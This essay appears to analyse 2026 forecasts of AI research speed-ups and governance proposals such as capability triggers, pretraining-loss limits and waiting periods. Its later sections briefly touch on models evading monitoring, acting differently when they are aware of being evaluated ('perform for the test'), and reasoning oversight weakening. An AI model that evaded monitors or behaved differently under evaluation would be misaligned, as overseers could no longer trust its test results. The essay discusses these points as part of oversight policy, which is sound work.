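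Researchers need computing power as well as labour to improve software. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights, labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up. Cotra allows for a software speed-up of two to three times, which takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the same speed-up takes even more labour. Cotra estimates that it takes roughly ten times as much, with a lot of uncertainty. In informal reports, Anthropic's employees put their gain at about 12 times.

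Kokotajlo's median inputs from August imply a coding uplift of only 2.5 by mid-November. Coding is only part of research, so the two quantities are not quite the same. But AI probably helps more with coding than with research as a whole, so a like-for-like comparison would probably show an even wider gap.

Cotra's figure depends on which formula is used. Under the alternative formula, extra labour can at most double research output, so no amount of AI help could make software improve three times as fast. If METR is right about both the speed-up and its cause, the shortage of computing power must be less of an obstacle than that formula implies.

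### Keeping only the histories that fit

To repair the forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its parameter ranges. The model produces thousands of possible histories, each with different parameter values, and they discarded those that did not match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. In the remaining histories, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. They compared this approach with several simpler methods.

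| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rate of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own reports of their uplift | Mid-2028 |

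The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because AI already has good research taste in most of the surviving histories. In the typical one, its taste matches that of a median human researcher by September 2026. The model also includes further speed-ups from further automation, which a straight-line extrapolation leaves out.

The forecasters all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive sometime in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, but February 2027 is not their own prediction. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

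They also tried keeping only histories that had a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November. Adding the May condition pushes the date back, even though it is evidence of an earlier speed-up. Most histories that reach 1.7 in November were lower than 1.2 in May and are rising very steeply. A history that was already at 1.2 in May has risen more slowly since, and the model projects that the slower rise will continue.

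To see the size of the effect in a simplified example, suppose the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles at regular intervals and we want to know when AI will make progress five times as fast.

| Speed-up in May 2026 | Speed-up in November 2026 | Doubling time | Fivefold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.7 | 1.6 months | March 2027 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 months | July 2027 |

A difference of 0.15 in the May figure delays the result by four months. Outsiders would have struggled to notice such a difference at the time, and METR can only guess how AI's share of the acceleration changed over the year.

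### Is METR's estimate strong enough to carry the forecast?

Discarding every history that doesn't match an estimate treats the estimate as certain. Suppose a forecaster accepts the model's 4% chance that the true AI-driven speed-up was at least 1.7, and thinks METR was five times as likely to make the report it did if the speed-up was that high as if it was lower. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises from 4% to only 17%. For it to reach 50%, METR would have to have been 24 times as likely to make that report.

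But the starting 4% was probably too low, because it accounts for uncertainty about the parameters but not for the possibility that the model itself is wrong. A forecaster who allowed for that and started at 15% would reach 47% on the same evidence. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote. That report makes METR's result more believable, though it comes from the same company and probably from much of the same data.

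The shape of the index is also disputed. Mowshowitz accepts that the scores of Anthropic's public models, taken alone, could show a one-time jump with Claude Mythos and no change in slope. The unreleased models that METR added to the graph are hard to reconcile with that reading, but they fit dprkay's, in which the jump is followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the new trend starts ten weeks after the jump. dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old rate.

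METR's statement about training compute may not rule out the jump. dprkay points out that it could mean only that compute was not growing faster than before, which would still allow one unusually large model. Forecasting AI Futures had suggested this kind of explanation for Mythos Preview, which was in a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models, according to leaked information.

The AI-driven speed-up also depends on AI's share of the acceleration. The table repeats the earlier arithmetic for METR's guess of 80% and for an arbitrary lower share of 50%.

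| Reading of the index | Total speed-up | AI-driven, if AI's share is 50% | AI-driven, if AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| dprkay, level jump and rate change | 1.63 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| METR, top of the confidence interval | 2.8 | 1.90 | 2.44 |

Several people doubt that AI's share is as high as 80%. Tadepalli argues that more compute for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is separate from compute for experiments. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, doubling the compute for experiments would make software progress 1.4 times as fast with no help from AI.

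Hiring may also have contributed. dprkay notes that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report called it a major factor. A third favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was getting the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did, much of the acceleration could end once that benefit runs out.

All of this concerns one company, and a forecast for the industry needs evidence from more than one developer. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, and Naam finds that agents inside OpenAI and Google still handle much shorter tasks than benchmark-based forecasts imply. Anthropic could be ahead of both in using AI for research.

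Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. That seems reasonable given the evidence. METR's report is a good reason to expect faster progress than in the August forecasts, but not a good reason to treat the filtered model's February date as a central estimate.

### Where did the model go wrong?

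Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in the model's parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding by AI systems that fall just short of an Automated Coder. These systems matter because they can give a company much of the benefit of automation while it still employs programmers.

They also infer that each additional ECI point has recently added more to the uplift than earlier points did. If so, even a perfect forecast of capability scores would have missed the speed-up, because the mistake was in how the model converted capability into faster research.

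The old forecast was invalid in at least the mildest sense, which is that some inputs need revising. If METR's central estimate is right, the forecast also failed in the second sense, because a speed-up of 1.7 was outside any ordinary range the forecasters would have given.

Their date ranges have not failed yet. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, which is compatible with most of the new forecasts. Lifland's range began in June 2027, so a superhuman AI researcher in February would prove it wrong.

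Nobody has shown that the model's structure is wrong. Some of its histories did reach 1.7, and the repair relies on those histories to predict what comes next. If they reached 1.7 for the wrong reason, for example because an effect of extra computing power was modeled as an effect of AI, they will be a poor guide to 2027.

The forecasters had already published proposals to pace AI development before the August update, and the new estimate made those proposals more urgent rather than reversing them. But the advice could well reverse for someone who had planned around the forecasters' dates. In August, a government relying on Lifland's median of January 2030 for the Automated Coder could have begun a three-year safety programme and expected to finish in time. If the November forecast is right, the programme would end about two years too late.

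## How can forecasts and strategies allow for sudden gains?

Nobody can say when the next breakthrough in AI will come, but a forecast can still allow for breakthroughs. Planners can also choose plans that still work if the forecast is wrong, or tie their decisions to measured capability instead of dates. All of these methods help to some extent, but nearly all depend on somebody noticing a new capability in time.

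### A trend with random jumps

The simplest repair keeps the trend line and adds jumps to it. The economist Robert Merton did this for share prices in 1976, because prices that drift on most days sometimes leap on a single piece of news. Applied to AI, the model is

log of capability = starting level + steady trend + noise + jumps

The jumps arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and one jump makes the next neither more nor less likely. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The chance of exactly k jumps in t years is

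e^(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!

Capability growth can be measured in months of normal progress, where one month is the average monthly growth in the past. Past growth therefore averaged 12 of these months a year. Suppose it included a jump every two years of 7 months, the estimated size of Mythos Preview's lead at developing exploits. Jumps then supplied an average of 3.5 months of progress a year, and steady growth supplied the other 8.5.

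Over the next two years, steady progress adds 17 months, and the expected number of jumps is one. Ignoring the noise, the possible outcomes are:

| Jumps in two years | Chance | Total progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 17 months |
| One | 37% | 24 months |
| Two or more | 26% | 31 months or more |

The average is still 24 months of normal progress, as on a plain trend line, but there is now about a one in four chance of at least 31 months. If a dangerous capability is 30 months of normal progress away, the plain trend line puts it beyond the end of a two-year plan, while the jump model gives a 26% chance that it arrives before then.

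A forecaster who adds jumps to the old average of 12 months a year counts the past jumps twice, because that average already includes them. The forecast is then 24 + 7 = 31 months, which is 7 too many. But a forecaster who fitted the trend line only to quiet years should add the jumps without subtracting anything.

Over a period as short as six months, there is a 78% chance of no jump, in which case AI makes 4.25 months of progress instead of 6. Most half-years would therefore look disappointing even though the underlying trend had not changed, which may be part of the reason people keep saying AI has stalled.

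The model's weak point is the jump rate, which is hard to estimate from only a few jumps. If one jump occurred in two years, the standard 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from one jump every 80 years to almost three a year. With four jumps in eight years, the interval would still run from one every seven years to more than one a year.

People also disagree about what counts as a jump. Separate trend lines for reasoning models show a jump in 2024 worth about nine months of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes the same period as a 90% acceleration in April 2024, which is a change in rate and so doesn't count as a jump. Someone who tracks twenty benchmarks will also see more jumps than someone who tracks one index. Jumps may also cluster if one discovery leads to another, which would violate the Poisson assumption.

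The size of a jump is uncertain too. The interval for Mythos Preview's lead ran from 3 to 13 months. Keeping the average at 12 months a year and the rate at one jump every two years, the choice of size changes the range a lot:

| Size of each jump | No jump (37%) | One jump (37%) | Two or more (26%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21 | 24 | 27 or more |
| 7 months | 17 | 24 | 31 or more |
| 13 months | 11 | 24 | 37 or more |

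A model that adds jumps to a steady trend takes three parameters as given instead of one: the steady rate, the jump rate and the jump size. If AI starts to make breakthroughs more frequent, a fixed jump rate will go out of date just as a fixed doubling time does. I would still prefer this model to a trend line without jumps for forecasts of a year or two, because a rough guess at the jump rate is better than implicitly assuming it is zero.

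### Other ways to widen a forecast

Over longer periods, uncertainty about the growth rate matters more than jumps. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about the rate has a standard deviation of 4 months of progress per year. After six months, this contributes a standard deviation of 2 months to the forecast, compared with 3.5 from the jumps in the example. After five years, it contributes 20 months, compared with 11 from jumps.

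Forecasters can allow for sudden gains by using a range of growth rates instead of one, but the resulting forecast may be too vague to act on. If the doubling time is equally likely to be 4 or 8 months, capability could grow 64-fold or eightfold in two years. A planner who uses the average doubling time of 6 months will expect 16-fold growth, although the average of the two outcomes is 36-fold.

Forecasters can also mix several curves, such as a straight line and one that accelerates, and weight each by how well it predicted past results. This allows for errors in the trend's shape as well as its slope. But the data often don't show which weights are right, since several accelerating curves did about equally well in Epoch's comparison. Averaging the curves into a single curve also brings back the problem Todd had when averaging two trends.

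Forecasters usually compare methods by backtesting, or predicting known results from older ones, as Epoch did with its curves. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Some predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or computing power. Others first predict a general measure, such as a chess-style rating based on people's votes, and convert that into a score. If no jumps occurred in the test period, backtesting will favor a method that ignores them.

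The same research partly addresses the problem of abilities that people discover late. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where several of the researchers worked, published two forecasts for each of three agent benchmarks. The lower forecast is for AI with basic instructions and tools, and the higher one is for AI with optimised instructions and tools. A defender should probably plan around the higher forecast, since attackers have strong reason to optimise the AI they use.

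The easiest improvement may be to forecast more often and score the ranges. A common scoring rule for an 80% range adds the range's width to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. In the jump example, one forecaster might give a range of 21 to 27 months and another 17 to 31. If the outcome is 24, the first scores 6 and the second 14. If it is 17 or 31, the first scores 46 and the second still scores 14. Over many forecasts, the rule penalizes both false confidence and ranges so wide that they can't miss.

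Frequent updates also have limits. The AI Futures Project improved its next forecast by filtering its simulated histories in November, but this could not help anyone who had already committed to a plan in August.

### Finding the point where a plan fails

A planner can instead start from the decision and ask how wrong the forecast would have to be before a different plan became better. To find out, the planner tests each plan across many values of the uncertain numbers and looks for the point where the best plan changes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one such point is the distance above the safety threshold at which racing became better than pausing.

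Suppose an agency wants protections in place before an AI capability that is 30 months away at the normal rate of progress. The full programme takes 24 months. A narrow programme takes 15 months and provides 70% of the protection. A staged programme delivers the narrow part at month 15 and the rest at month 27, three months later than the full programme, because working in two steps is slower.

If progress follows the trend line, the full programme looks like the obvious choice because it finishes with six months to spare. The table below shows how much of the protection each plan would have ready in time, on average, if steady progress is 8.5 months a year and each jump adds 7 months. More frequent jumps therefore mean faster progress overall.

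| Average time between jumps | Full programme | Narrow programme | Staged programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 91% | 70% | 96% |
| 2 years | 74% | 68% | 89% |
| 1 year | 41% | 61% | 71% |

If the agency can choose only between the full and narrow programmes, the recommended choice changes when jumps come about every 20 months instead of every 24. Nobody can measure the jump rate that precisely, so the agency should not base its choice on it. The staged programme does better than both at every rate in the table. It delays the last part by three months and may cost more, but the agency can adopt it without first winning an argument about AI timelines.

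Not every problem has such a convenient option. Where it doesn't, the exercise at least tells people which number is worth measuring better.

Planners can test their plans against different sizes of loss as well as different dates. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An insurer can estimate the cost of a given disaster without predicting when AI will make it possible. But deciding how much to spend on preventing the disaster still requires a forecast of how likely it is.

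### Rules that start when a capability arrives

A capability trigger requires new safeguards once an AI passes a specified test, whenever that happens, rather than by a fixed date such as January 2028. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety research, points out that such "if-then" commitments suit people with very different beliefs about how fast AI will progress. Someone who expects a dangerous capability in 2035 can agree to the same rule as someone who expects it next year.

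Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and some developers have since published detailed frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers use these frameworks to specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons. One test for this capability compares how often novices with and without access to the AI succeed at a simulated version of the main steps.

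A trigger still has to allow for jumps, because tests are periodic and safeguards take time to build. Suppose a company tests its AI every three months and needs four months to respond. If progress is smooth, the trigger has to be set at least seven months of progress below the dangerous level. If a jump equal to seven months of progress could also happen in that time, the margin has to be 14 months. If no jump happens, the larger margin makes the company take precautions seven months earlier than it needed to.

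A company that can delay a model's release until the safeguards are ready needs a smaller margin against misuse by customers, but it still needs a margin against dangers that arise inside the company before release.

Open Philanthropy also warns that these commitments rely on accurate evaluations, and says the field is not on track to provide them. Saturated tests are a large part of the problem. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that companies justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its risks cannot exceed some upper bound. Failure on a hard test is evidence for such a bound, so companies lose that evidence when a model passes every test.

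One suggestion in that post is to use problems nobody has solved, such as the open problems in FrontierMath. These can't run out in the same way, but they make awkward triggers because nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is, and an AI that fails at one may still be very good at writing exploits.

### A shared limit on pretraining loss

A trigger for a named ability doesn't protect against abilities that nobody thought to name. Pachocki of OpenAI wants to fill this gap with pretraining loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's argument that surprising new capabilities mainly come from progress on compression, which is equivalent to predicting text better. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and says "we may not be testing for them today".

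If the figures use natural logarithms, a model in that range is about as uncertain about the next chunk of text as someone guessing between two equally likely options. At the rate METR has measured since February 2026, OpenAI's loss would fall through this narrow range in about seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the earlier rate.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading an AI's written reasoning for signs of trouble, which Pachocki expects to work less well as models improve. Faster progress would bring developers to a limit sooner but would not let them past it, so the rule doesn't depend on forecasting the rate of progress correctly.

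Kaplan, Pachocki's counterpart at Anthropic, replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most basic drawback is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with o3. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability scale, against 149 for o3. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable system.

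Kaplan also argues that developers could cheat with almost no sacrifice, by changing their training so that loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a developer trains a model never to produce the letter Z. Loss depends on the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the text it sees, so giving Z a probability of zero would make the loss infinite, even though the model would still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch this trick easily, but subtler ones are likely to exist, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

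Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Comparing companies is also difficult for a more practical reason. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54, so the second looks far closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this particular distortion. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could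 fairly easily prepare a shared set of test texts.

They support the proposal despite its faults because they think an imperfect standard can be improved and people would probably notice blatant cheating. Their main reservation is about what happens when a limit ends. If researchers keep finding better training methods during a year-long limit, the company will end the year with a backlog of unused improvements, rather like the one gw thinks OpenAI released in 2026. It could then make up much of the lost ground in a single training run, so the limit would have delayed progress but led to a level jump later.

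Larsen and colleagues note that a limit is harmful overall only if the later burst of gains does more damage than the extra time was worth. They would prefer to restrict research on better pretraining methods as well. They also think existing base models may be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a cap on loss would not work for long.

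Kaplan proposes tracking three more things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. In principle, these cover the gaps, but the last is very hard to measure, as METR's wide range for Anthropic showed.

Limits on computing power have the same weakness as limits on loss, because both restrict only one source of progress. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned early in 2025 that laws around the world assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning. Pretraining sped up again in 2026, without necessarily using enormous amounts of computing power. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released that year took less than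 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and a rule that applied only above that figure would have missed them.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would instead cap the share of a company's computing power that goes into improving capabilities, and have auditors check it. This wouldn't require measuring capability. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, by a year. But when the cap ended, a company could switch the unused chips back to capabilities research.

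### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow their capability gains so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

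The effect depends on how useful the new model is. If researchers carry on with the old model during a wait of w days, and the new one would have made them s times as fast, then

delay to the next model = w × (1 − 1/s)

| How much the new model speeds up research | Delay from a 75-day wait | Delay from a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 13 days | 2 days |
| 2 times | 38 days | 7 days |
| 10 times | 68 days | 13 days |

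The rule has little effect while AI helps only modestly with research and more effect as AI takes over the work, so it tightens without anyone having to forecast the speed-up. It also limits the feedback loop, because with waits of 60 to 90 days a company could go through at most four to six generations of much stronger models a year, however good its AI became at research.

But the rule doesn't limit how much better each generation can be, so it does more to slow a rate change than to prevent a level jump. Someone also has to decide which models count as "much stronger". A company could avoid the rule by making a series of small improvements, and the rule would have the same measurement problems that Kaplan found in a limit on loss.

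The wait mainly provides time for testing. Two or three months may be enough to find a flaw in a particular model, but not to solve a research problem. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees with Amodei on roughly this point. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

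A small delay in training a model can also delay dangerous capabilities by much less. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

### Preparing society for whatever arrives

All of these rules try to control or track what AI can do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on what happens outside the laboratory. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. Two of them made a similar case in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. The 2026 paper recommends a broad range of defences centred on societal resilience,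 which it calls the most neglected part at present.

Resilience is the ability to absorb damage and recover from it, and many measures that improve it are worth taking at any level of AI capability. Suppose that a region's hospitals face 100 cyberattacks a year, and that each successful one shuts a hospital's systems for 20 days. Good backups would cut this to 2 days. If 2% of attacks succeed, the backups reduce the total disruption from 40 days to 4. If better AI raises the success rate to 40%, they reduce it from 800 days to 80, which is also a 90% reduction.

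Resilience makes a plan less sensitive to the forecast, but the forecast still affects how much to spend on backups. Backups that save 36 days of disruption may not be worth their cost to a small hospital, while backups that save 720 days across the region almost certainly are.

The argument about slow institutions is also stronger for AI's benefits than for its dangers. A hospital may take years to reorganise its work around AI, so a sudden gain in capability won't immediately change its staffing. But an attacker can use a new exploit without waiting for the hospital, which may stay vulnerable for months because it is slow to install a fix. Recovery from some harms may also be impossible, which is presumably why Kapoor and colleagues keep alignment as one of their defences.

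Resilience may be less neglected than it was, at least in promised money. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. But money alone won't be enough if society becomes more fragile at the same time. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to protect against the risks.

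### Capabilities that nobody sees in time

A new capability can go unnoticed because a company keeps it secret, no test measures it, or users discover it only after release. Forecasts and strategies differ in how they allow for these cases.

| Approach | Hidden inside a company | Not measured by any test | Noticed only after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with jumps or wide ranges | Starts from too low a level | Leaves the ability out | Has underestimated both the level and past jumps |
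| Stress-tested plan | The deadline may already have passed | Nobody thinks to vary it | Leaves little time to switch plans |
| Capability trigger | Outsiders can't tell that the company crossed it | Never takes effect | Takes effect once users have the ability |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Works only if the company reports its loss honestly | Can still work if the ability comes from pretraining | No help, since the loss has not changed |
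| Wait before use in research | Fails if the company uses the model secretly | Helps only if testers find the ability during the wait | Too late |
| Resilience | Helps, though defenders get no warning | Helps if the damage takes a familiar form | Helps with recovery more than prevention |

Secrecy is already a practical problem. Anthropic's newly published charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that it had not released by early December. 机器之心 notes that the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public system. A trigger based on public models would have missed it. Amodei's proposals include placing outside evaluators within companies, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists as embedded evaluators "with employee-like access". This would help if the evaluators could report what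 they found.

Better access won't reveal an ability that the tests fail to measure. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that benchmarks fail to capture how models "perform for the test", and proposes oversight through open-ended inquiry. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated. An investigator who can follow up on odd behaviour is more likely to find something unexpected than one who gives a fixed exam, but such inquiry is slow and doesn't produce a number that could serve as a trigger.

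Developers can look for abilities that emerge after release by repeating their tests whenever users find better tools or more effective instructions. The results can change a great deal, as they did when AISI raised its token limit. If the results are bad, a developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.
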